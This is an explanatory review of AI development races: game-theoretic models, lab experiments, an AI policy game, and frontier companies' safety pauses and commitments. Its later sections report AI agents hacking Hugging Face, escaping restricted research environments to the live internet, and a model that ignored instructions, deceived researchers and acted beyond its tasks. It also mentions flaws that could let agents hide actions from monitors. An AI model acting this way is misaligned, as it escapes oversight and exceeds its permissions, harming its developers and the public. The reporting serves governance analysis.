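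Players in this example bear the shared loss whether they lead or follow, so it does not affect their choice between the two. They deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, the point at which an 80% chance of winning it covers the cost of 10. However, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows.

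A private liability falls only on the player that deploys. If it makes the leader forfeit a further 1,000 when its AI is unsafe, deploying yields −230 in the example, so the leader would rather let its rival go first. The rival faces the same liability, so it would wait too. Both hold back until the prize reaches 262.5, where their combined gains cover their combined losses. The required liability is twice each player's loss of 500 because the leader must account for the damage to both.

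Nobody could collect this money after a global catastrophe, so the developer would have to hand it over beforehand. Tan suggests bonds or escrow accounts that the developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. A liability of 100 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5.

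Sharing the prize works on the other side of the comparison, by reducing the reward for being first. If the loser gets half, that reward disappears, and each player would rather let the other bear the cost of deployment. But the split has to be nearly equal to raise the threshold much. In the example, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 25 if the loser gets 25%, to 62.5 at 40%, and to 262.5 only at 47.6%. A winner with a decisive advantage could also refuse to share. A court might enforce the agreement between two companies in the same country, but not between rival states.

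Concern about safety can even speed up this race. Suppose a player believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If one of them is certain to deploy, the player expects to lose 100 from disaster if it goes first and 150 if it goes second. It would accept the cost of 10 and deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A "warning shot", a smaller accident that convinces everyone that disaster would be worse than they had thought, would strengthen this motive unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

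Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that greater danger favours pacing. The results conflict because the models make different assumptions about the rival. In Tan's model, a player can only lead or follow, so waiting never prevents deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's, restraint can prevent the disaster because the rival may slow down too. Tan's paper contrasts its own result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research institute RAND, who find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model it is already under way. Fear of catastrophe is therefore more likely to restrain developers who think their caution can still affect what others do.

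### Sanctions and rewards in a larger industry

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing best, rather than two or three companies that can watch one another closely. In each round of a race, a developer either takes precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and works faster. Skipping them risks a disaster that would wipe out only that developer's gains.

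When the prize is large and close, the need for regulation depends on the risk of disaster and on how much time developers save by skipping precautions. Suppose skipping them makes developers 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers who share a prize then do better than two careful ones if the risk is below 33%, because the extra speed outweighs the chance of losing the prize in a disaster. Above 33%, both would be better off careful, but careless developers still beat careful ones to the prize, so others copy them. Imitation favours precautions only when the risk exceeds 78%. Regulation can therefore help developers when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Outside that range, their own choices already match their common interest.

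In a model by Han and colleagues, careful developers can sanction careless ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. A sanction slows both developers. If it is strong enough to stop the careless developer altogether, and slows the sanctioner by as much, careful development prevails wherever regulation is needed. But sanctions can also reduce innovation that was worth its risk. Careful developers can instead reward one another by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up safe work. Han and colleagues find several situations in which rewards make development both faster and safer without reducing worthwhile innovation.

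The balance changes again when the prize is distant and developers care more about income from each product along the way. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe such cases where the risk is low and developers take more precautions than is good for them as a group. Punishing carelessness in these cases would suppress harmless innovation, so a regulator should encourage faster work instead.

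Cimpeanu and colleagues also study who competes with whom, and find that unsafe behaviour becomes less common when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, but not when all have the same number. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on its few well-connected developers.

These models fit frontier AI imperfectly. A 30% risk of disaster counts as acceptable in the example because only the careless developer suffers from it, whereas the harm that most concerns regulators falls on other people. Imitation among 100 or more developers also better describes the many firms that build products on AI models than the handful of companies at the frontier. The general lesson about regulation is sounder: a rule that suits a short race for a large prize can do harm in a steady market with small risks.

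### Which levers work across the models

The same few levers appear in several of these models, but most of them work only under certain conditions.

| Lever | Works when | Fails or has little effect when |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule on speed | Somebody can enforce it | Extra time brings no progress on safety |
| One developer's restraint | Rivals respond by slowing down | Rivals race regardless |
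| Required safety spending | The work reduces risk by more than faster racing adds | Developers use up the benefit by going faster |
| Liability | It falls on the developer that deploys | The damage exceeds anything the developer could pay |
| Sharing the prize | The split is nearly equal and binding | The winner can refuse to pay |
| Openness about capabilities | Rivals have time to respond | A small lead decides the race |

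The most consistent result is that a smaller reward for arriving first makes developers more careful. It holds in Gan's model of three companies and Tan's model of two players. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise found that races are usually safer when a small lead doesn't settle the outcome. A common rule also repeatedly works better than one developer's restraint, from the simple two-firm table to Gan's calculation, but how much better depends heavily on the assumed prize and danger. Gan's 27% is therefore not an estimate of what one real company could achieve.

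Retaliation is less reliable. It sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that cheats gains only a modest lead and the firms compete indefinitely. In Han and colleagues' model, developers that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move do not make the population safer, probably because a careless rival gets ahead in the first round and wins the prize before retaliation can matter.

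The same problem limits what openness can achieve near the end of a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm a developer that can see its rival is years from AGI. But a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring is therefore more useful early on, or together with an agreement to share the prize.

None of the models in this section establishes how slow development should be, because their measures of the common good count only the developers' gains and losses. Gan's common rule, for instance, omits both the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from having better AI sooner. A government that counted both might choose a slower or faster pace than the companies would choose together.

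## Experiments and simulation games

Experimenters test such models by putting people in a simplified race, paying them according to how well they do, and recording their choices. Domingos and Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026.

### A race with private risk

Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them in a technology race, with each person running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the two were level,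 they got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind faced no such risk and kept their payments from each round.

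Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each player sticks to one choice throughout. Two Safe players each earn 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59 each. A player who is always Unsafe against a Safe opponent earns 9 × 2.4 + 100, or 121.6, if there is no setback. A 60% chance of a setback that wipes out all of it reduces the expected payoff to 48.6.

| Expected payoff to a player who is | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
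|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the best reply to Safe is Safe and the best reply to Unsafe is Unsafe, so mutual safety is stable if each player expects the other to be Safe, as in the second of the two-firm tables at the start. At 60%, Safe is the better choice only if a player is at least 68% sure that the opponent will be Safe, but at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

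The real participants could change their choice in every round, which makes mutual safety harder to sustain. A player who goes Unsafe once against an opponent who is always Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one Unsafe round out of nine carries only a 10% risk, so going Unsafe once raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99.4. Players can deter this by copying each other's last move. In Domingos and Han's calculations with four simple strategies, starting Safe and then copying the opponent is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90%, but not when it is 60%.

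### What the participants did

Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

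Domingos and Han added the 10% version to their original plan after the first participants behaved differently from what their model predicted. Participants in this version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two, but the difference was not significant in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The researchers also ran the versions one after another with different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

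The results did not support Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, and its findings are hypotheses that still need to be tested in a later experiment. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent, which is equivalent to a 50% chance rising to about 70%.

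The size of this effect depends on the type of regression. Domingos and Han preregistered a type that gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the effect of the opponent's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory regression, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore arise because some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout.

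The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in the regression that included the player's first move, and not significant without it. But after playing Unsafe themselves, leaders were slightly more likely than laggards to play Unsafe again.

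Laggards' behaviour could also have a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, and choosing Unsafe yields 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent does. A player who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe at no risk. A real company that is behind does face a risk, because its system can cause an accident even if it is not the most advanced.

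The study's most important limitation for AI governance is that the risk was private. A setback cost a player their own earnings but did not affect the opponent, so the study does not test how people behave when one developer's carelessness could ruin everyone. It also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because every participant had a rival. Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could stop unsafe behaviour from spreading between rivals. That would make sense if people do copy each other, but the experiment did not test any of these measures.

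### Language models in the same race

Experiments like this are slow and expensive to run with people, which is a reason to try language models instead. In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Domingos and Han, compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds of the same game. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

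GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but it seems to have chosen its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 differed from people by playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is closer to the best strategy under the payoff table than anything the human participants did.

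The models' play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The comparison somewhat favours people, because it includes 340 of them and only 60 sequences from each model, but a larger sample of the models' games would probably not close so wide a gap.

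A model can also make sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated that state correctly after a move only 22% of the time. More capable models may do better, but researchers still need to check that a model can follow the game before they interpret its choices as strategy.

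Wording made an even bigger difference. When the prompt described a company's executive as very tolerant of risk rather than very averse to it, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. An experimenter could therefore get nearly any level of recklessness from some models by rewriting the description. By contrast, people's measured risk tolerance was almost unrelated to how they played. Pham and colleagues warn that a model that matches a human average may not be reasoning as people do, and they do not treat its play as a substitute for human data.

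### A danger that everyone shares

Economists have studied shared catastrophes in experiments designed with climate change in mind. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate, so the results could apply to any danger that people can avoid only by acting together.

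Each student had 20 poker chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to a common project. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each student first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then saw everyone's proposals and pledges and decided how much to contribute.

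If all ten students contribute 15 chips each, the group just reaches 150 and nobody gains by holding back, because keeping one expensive chip saves €1 but brings on the €15 loss. But if nobody else contributes, one student cannot reach the target alone, and even a cheap chip costs more than the €0.05 it earns its owner. There are again two equilibria, and the students need only trust one another enough to reach the better one.

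In another version, a spinning wheel set the danger point after the students had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. Each chip contributed beyond the hundredth lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. Together with the usual €0.05, this made an expensive chip worth €0.20 to the student who gave it up and €2 to the whole group. The chip cost €1, so the group would do best if students contributed all 200 chips, but each student would do better by keeping the expensive ones. These incentives match the first of the two-firm tables, in which trust is not enough.

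Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each version.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average contribution by a group | Students who gave less than they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 8 of 10 | 150.9 chips | 2% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 chips | 2% |
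| The danger point | 0 of 10 | 77.2 chips | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 chips | 75% |

The two groups that failed with full information did so because one student in each contributed far less than they had pledged. When the danger point was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four reduced the chance of catastrophe to between 80% and 93%, but all four lost when the wheel was spun.

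Students who did not know the danger point pledged about 16 chips each on average, slightly more than those who knew it, but then contributed about half of that. A large pledge was therefore informative only when the student making it had a reason to keep it.

Other experiments support the main result. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2015), every group that knew the danger point succeeded, and groups generally did worse when they were uncertain about it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a sharp cutoff and fail when it was above, and their experiment confirmed this.

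Such a line follows from the payoffs in the 2012 experiment. If the danger point could lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an additional €1 chip reduces a student's expected loss by €15/*w* and earns €0.05, so it is worth its cost only if *w* is below about 16. Halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the chip's value from €0.20 to €0.35, still far below its cost.

The students who did not know where the danger point was contributed almost 80 chips per group, although the prediction from self-interest alone was zero. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on these experiments, notes that groups cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none.

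Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers could lose control of it, so frontier AI looks more like the versions of the game in which groups failed. If the results carry over, showing where the danger begins would encourage cooperation more than showing how bad a catastrophe would be. Research that narrows the range only somewhat may change nothing, because developers would still gain by going a little further. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change the payoffs rather than rely on fear. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

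The experiment may be too pessimistic about AI developers because the students contributed once and simultaneously, so they could not respond to one another's choices, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do by slowing down. It may also be too optimistic, because a student who contributed less gained only the money they kept, whereas a developer that defects from an agreement might win the whole market.

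### Intelligence Rising

Players in laboratory games choose between two buttons or decide what to do with a stack of chips. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets players do almost anything a government or company could try. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all.

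Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing states (the United States and China) and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out how the world has changed and tells the players. Research moves the teams towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game.

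AI companies arranged four of the games, and think tanks or other non-profits arranged seven. Many of the rest were for students or people in training. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

Companies often raced each other. They told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it a low priority internally. The teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of trained models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Governments mostly reacted to events, and did so slowly.

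Cooperation usually occurred only when a government nationalised its companies or formed a partnership with them. Players did agree to slow down in some cases, but they found it hard to trust one another and often deceived their partners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. They also came to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as critical to an agreement, because a state that expects to keep its independence has less to fear from finishing second.

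In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced technology at the same time, whereas the simplest race models have a single winner. Players seem to have raced despite these ties, perhaps because they could not know in advance how close the finish would be. Ties might be expected to calm the race, since in most of the models developers were more careful when the reward for being first was smaller.

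The three facilitators who reported these observations had a large influence on the games. They helped design Intelligence Rising, decided during play whether an action worked and how safe an advanced system was, and then wrote the paper with a fourth colleague who had not run any games. If facilitators expect races to end in conflict, their rulings can make that more likely. The three also discussed their games with one another, so their accounts are not independent. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports and memory for the rest, so the paper describes outcomes as common or typical without counting them.

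The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. An executive who plays for an afternoon also doesn't have to answer to shareholders or risk a salary. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners might overlook, such as a military strike by the side that is behind, than for estimating how likely those moves are.

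Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and its sessions did not systematically compare one set of institutions with another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a type of policy game that makes such comparisons by changing the conditions and observing how decisions differ. Researchers could assign the rules at random, as economists did in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For example, half of the games might include embedded evaluators. People who had no part in the design could facilitate all the games, and researchers could record how often the companies delayed a release.

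## What AI companies did when safety cost them something

AI companies' past decisions are useful evidence, even though nobody can randomly assign companies to different rules. The strength of that evidence depends on what the company gave up, who or what forced the decision, how long it lasted, and whether another motive explains it equally well. The best evidence that concern about long-term harm can outweigh the three incentives would be a company that gave up something valuable for months, under no pressure and with no commercial reason, but no case so far meets all these conditions.

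### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that specifies when dangerous capabilities require particular safeguards or a halt. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

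Taken literally, these conditions are strict, since weakening a safeguard usually adds some risk, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The clause might discourage carelessness, much as the threat of a renewed race keeps both firms slow in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It might equally give managers who want to ship a product an excuse to cut a test. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. Critics also objected that testing a model's capacity to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

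Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one needed. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

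Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes its promises to delay depend on rivals. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working threshold is a model that could produce in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
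|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
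| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless, which is the situation in the race models. Anthropic has promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting, because no competitor is close, or when its rivals are also being careful. The second promise resembles the choice of a firm in the second two-firm table, which does best by being careful if its rival is. Even then, Anthropic needs strong evidence about other companies' safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

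Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from the safety measures it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

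This argument has some force, but it doesn't show that restraint by one company is worthless. In Gan's model, one company's slowdown achieved 27% of what a common rule would, although the company gave up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. Anthropic could reply that the model leaves out the safety research and policy influence the company would lose by falling behind. Anthropic gave up its promise before it had to stop while others continued, and it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so neither side can cite a real case.

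Tegmark thinks the companies brought the change on themselves. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he told Axios, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. GovAI says safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, a company that weakens its framework may also affect what legislators consider normal.

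Anthropic did add obligations to disclose its reasoning. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the remaining dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify them. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors' systems already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must approve the report. It also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". Outsiders may therefore learn more about why the company went ahead, but they have a weaker promise to hold it to.

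Some loosening has little to do with competition. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that trigger a full assessment of its models, from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. But frequent revision makes any promise harder to rely on, and Anthropic issued four more versions of its safety policy between April and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, still has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

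### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 mostly followed incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its scores shape its later behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks for models the company intended to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

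A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models may cost more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That cost continues for as long as the monitoring does. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, this time because a model called Astra had come close to the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

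The framework did affect how OpenAI released its models. On 1 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that top rating, "Critical", meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model that month. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for this kind of work, and offered it only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

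Restricting such a model loses OpenAI sales to the customers it excludes. But the customers it kept are probably those who value the product most, and an attack by a stranger using GPT-6 Cyber would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI also planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its security programme.

A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

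The pause was therefore more than symbolic. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. But OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, and outsiders could not fully check its repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

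Concern for the public probably doesn't fully explain either pause. OpenAI had self-interested reasons to pause after the incidents, because a company whose agents keep escaping has to fix its own systems, and further break-ins would expose it to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. The incidents may also have changed its managers' view of the danger, but the pauses would look much the same whether or not they did.

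OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, seems more costly. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Citing the New York Times, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

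These faults are dangerous, but they also make the product worse, because a business that gives an agent access to its accounts or code does not want it to lie about what it has done. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, like the agencies in Tsoy's model, which pay for accidents that hurt their own customers. A better test would be a model that pleased its customers but posed a serious risk to everyone else, which GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not do.

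OpenAI's customers also had close substitutes. The company had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before news of the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Sol followed, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was among the three highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI therefore gave up a particular model but went only a short time without a new flagship. How much the cancellation improved safety depends on whether the successor had the same faults.

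### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic may have made its largest sacrifice for safety when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. That would be a large loss in an industry where leads last only months, and the delay was far longer than either of OpenAI's pauses.

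But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he made it while arguing for slower development and preparing to sell shares to the public. Restricting access can also suit a company that lacks the computing power to serve every customer, or that can charge a few of them a high price. And a company that leads by several months can be more cautious than one level with its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when skill levels are public, the leader cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead.

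Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, which shows how a company can use its own restraint to argue against a common rule.

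The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is better documented. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

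Moving staff is harder to explain as publicity than changing a date, because those people are no longer making the next model more capable. Some of their work, however, still protects Anthropic's own models against theft. Amodei is unlikely to have invented the delay for his essay. The company had told investors in an October share prospectus of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes.

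Six weeks was a small loss at the rate Anthropic was progressing. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company that makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in a year would still make about 1.8 years' worth if it lost six weeks. Anthropic lost less than that, because it delayed only pretraining and other work could continue.

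Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it held back some newer models from general release until it had improved the filters that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described this more broadly as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If the pause lasts, it could cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because it affects products the company has already paid to build.

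Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not appear to mind. But the rise is weak evidence, because the stock was joining a set of global indexes at the close and funds that track those indexes had to buy it.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, addresses the risk that AI speeds up its own development, which METR's researchers thought was already happening at the company. But work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

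Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Dario's essay a step in the right direction but argued that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. On that view, a six-week delay is far too short, even if Anthropic made it entirely in good faith. According to thezvi, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

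The November delay also shows that a company can still hold back after weakening its promises. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its promises to delay so that they applied only when it had a clear lead or its competitors were careful. Its American rivals were only a few months behind, so its policy probably did not require it to wait. Anthropic waited anyway, but the weaker promise had left that decision to its judgement at the time.

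### Why the pattern is hard to read

These are fewer than ten decisions by three companies, nearly all made within a single year. Two of the companies made most of them, and those two differ in ownership, products and leadership, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one institution. Companies also have good reason to announce when they slowed down and to keep quiet about when they hurried. They have made many more safety decisions than these, and the missing ones probably reflect worse on them.

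Most information about costs and dates comes from the companies, and OpenAI chose when to reveal that its September pause had ended. Outsiders could judge future delays better if companies recorded their planned training and release dates with a third party in advance, as researchers register predictions before an experiment.

The timing makes it even harder to identify causes. From August to November 2026, companies faced public incidents, worried employees, government attention and, in Anthropic's case, a stock market listing. The Associated Press reported that pressure for a slowdown had grown as models appeared to evade human instructions. Restraint under those conditions is good evidence that incidents and scrutiny can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do without them, when only its own staff can see a risk.

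### Scoring companies against their promises

Systematic scoring avoids the problem of picking memorable cases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores 16 companies that signed up to eight commitments the Biden administration first announced in 2023. It uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments and gives credit only for behaviour that a company had disclosed publicly.

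The average company scored just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights against theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies have strong private reasons to prevent theft, so the zeros probably reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of security. Companies may also have legitimate reasons not to describe their defences. But rivals and regulators have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check, even if the company is keeping it.

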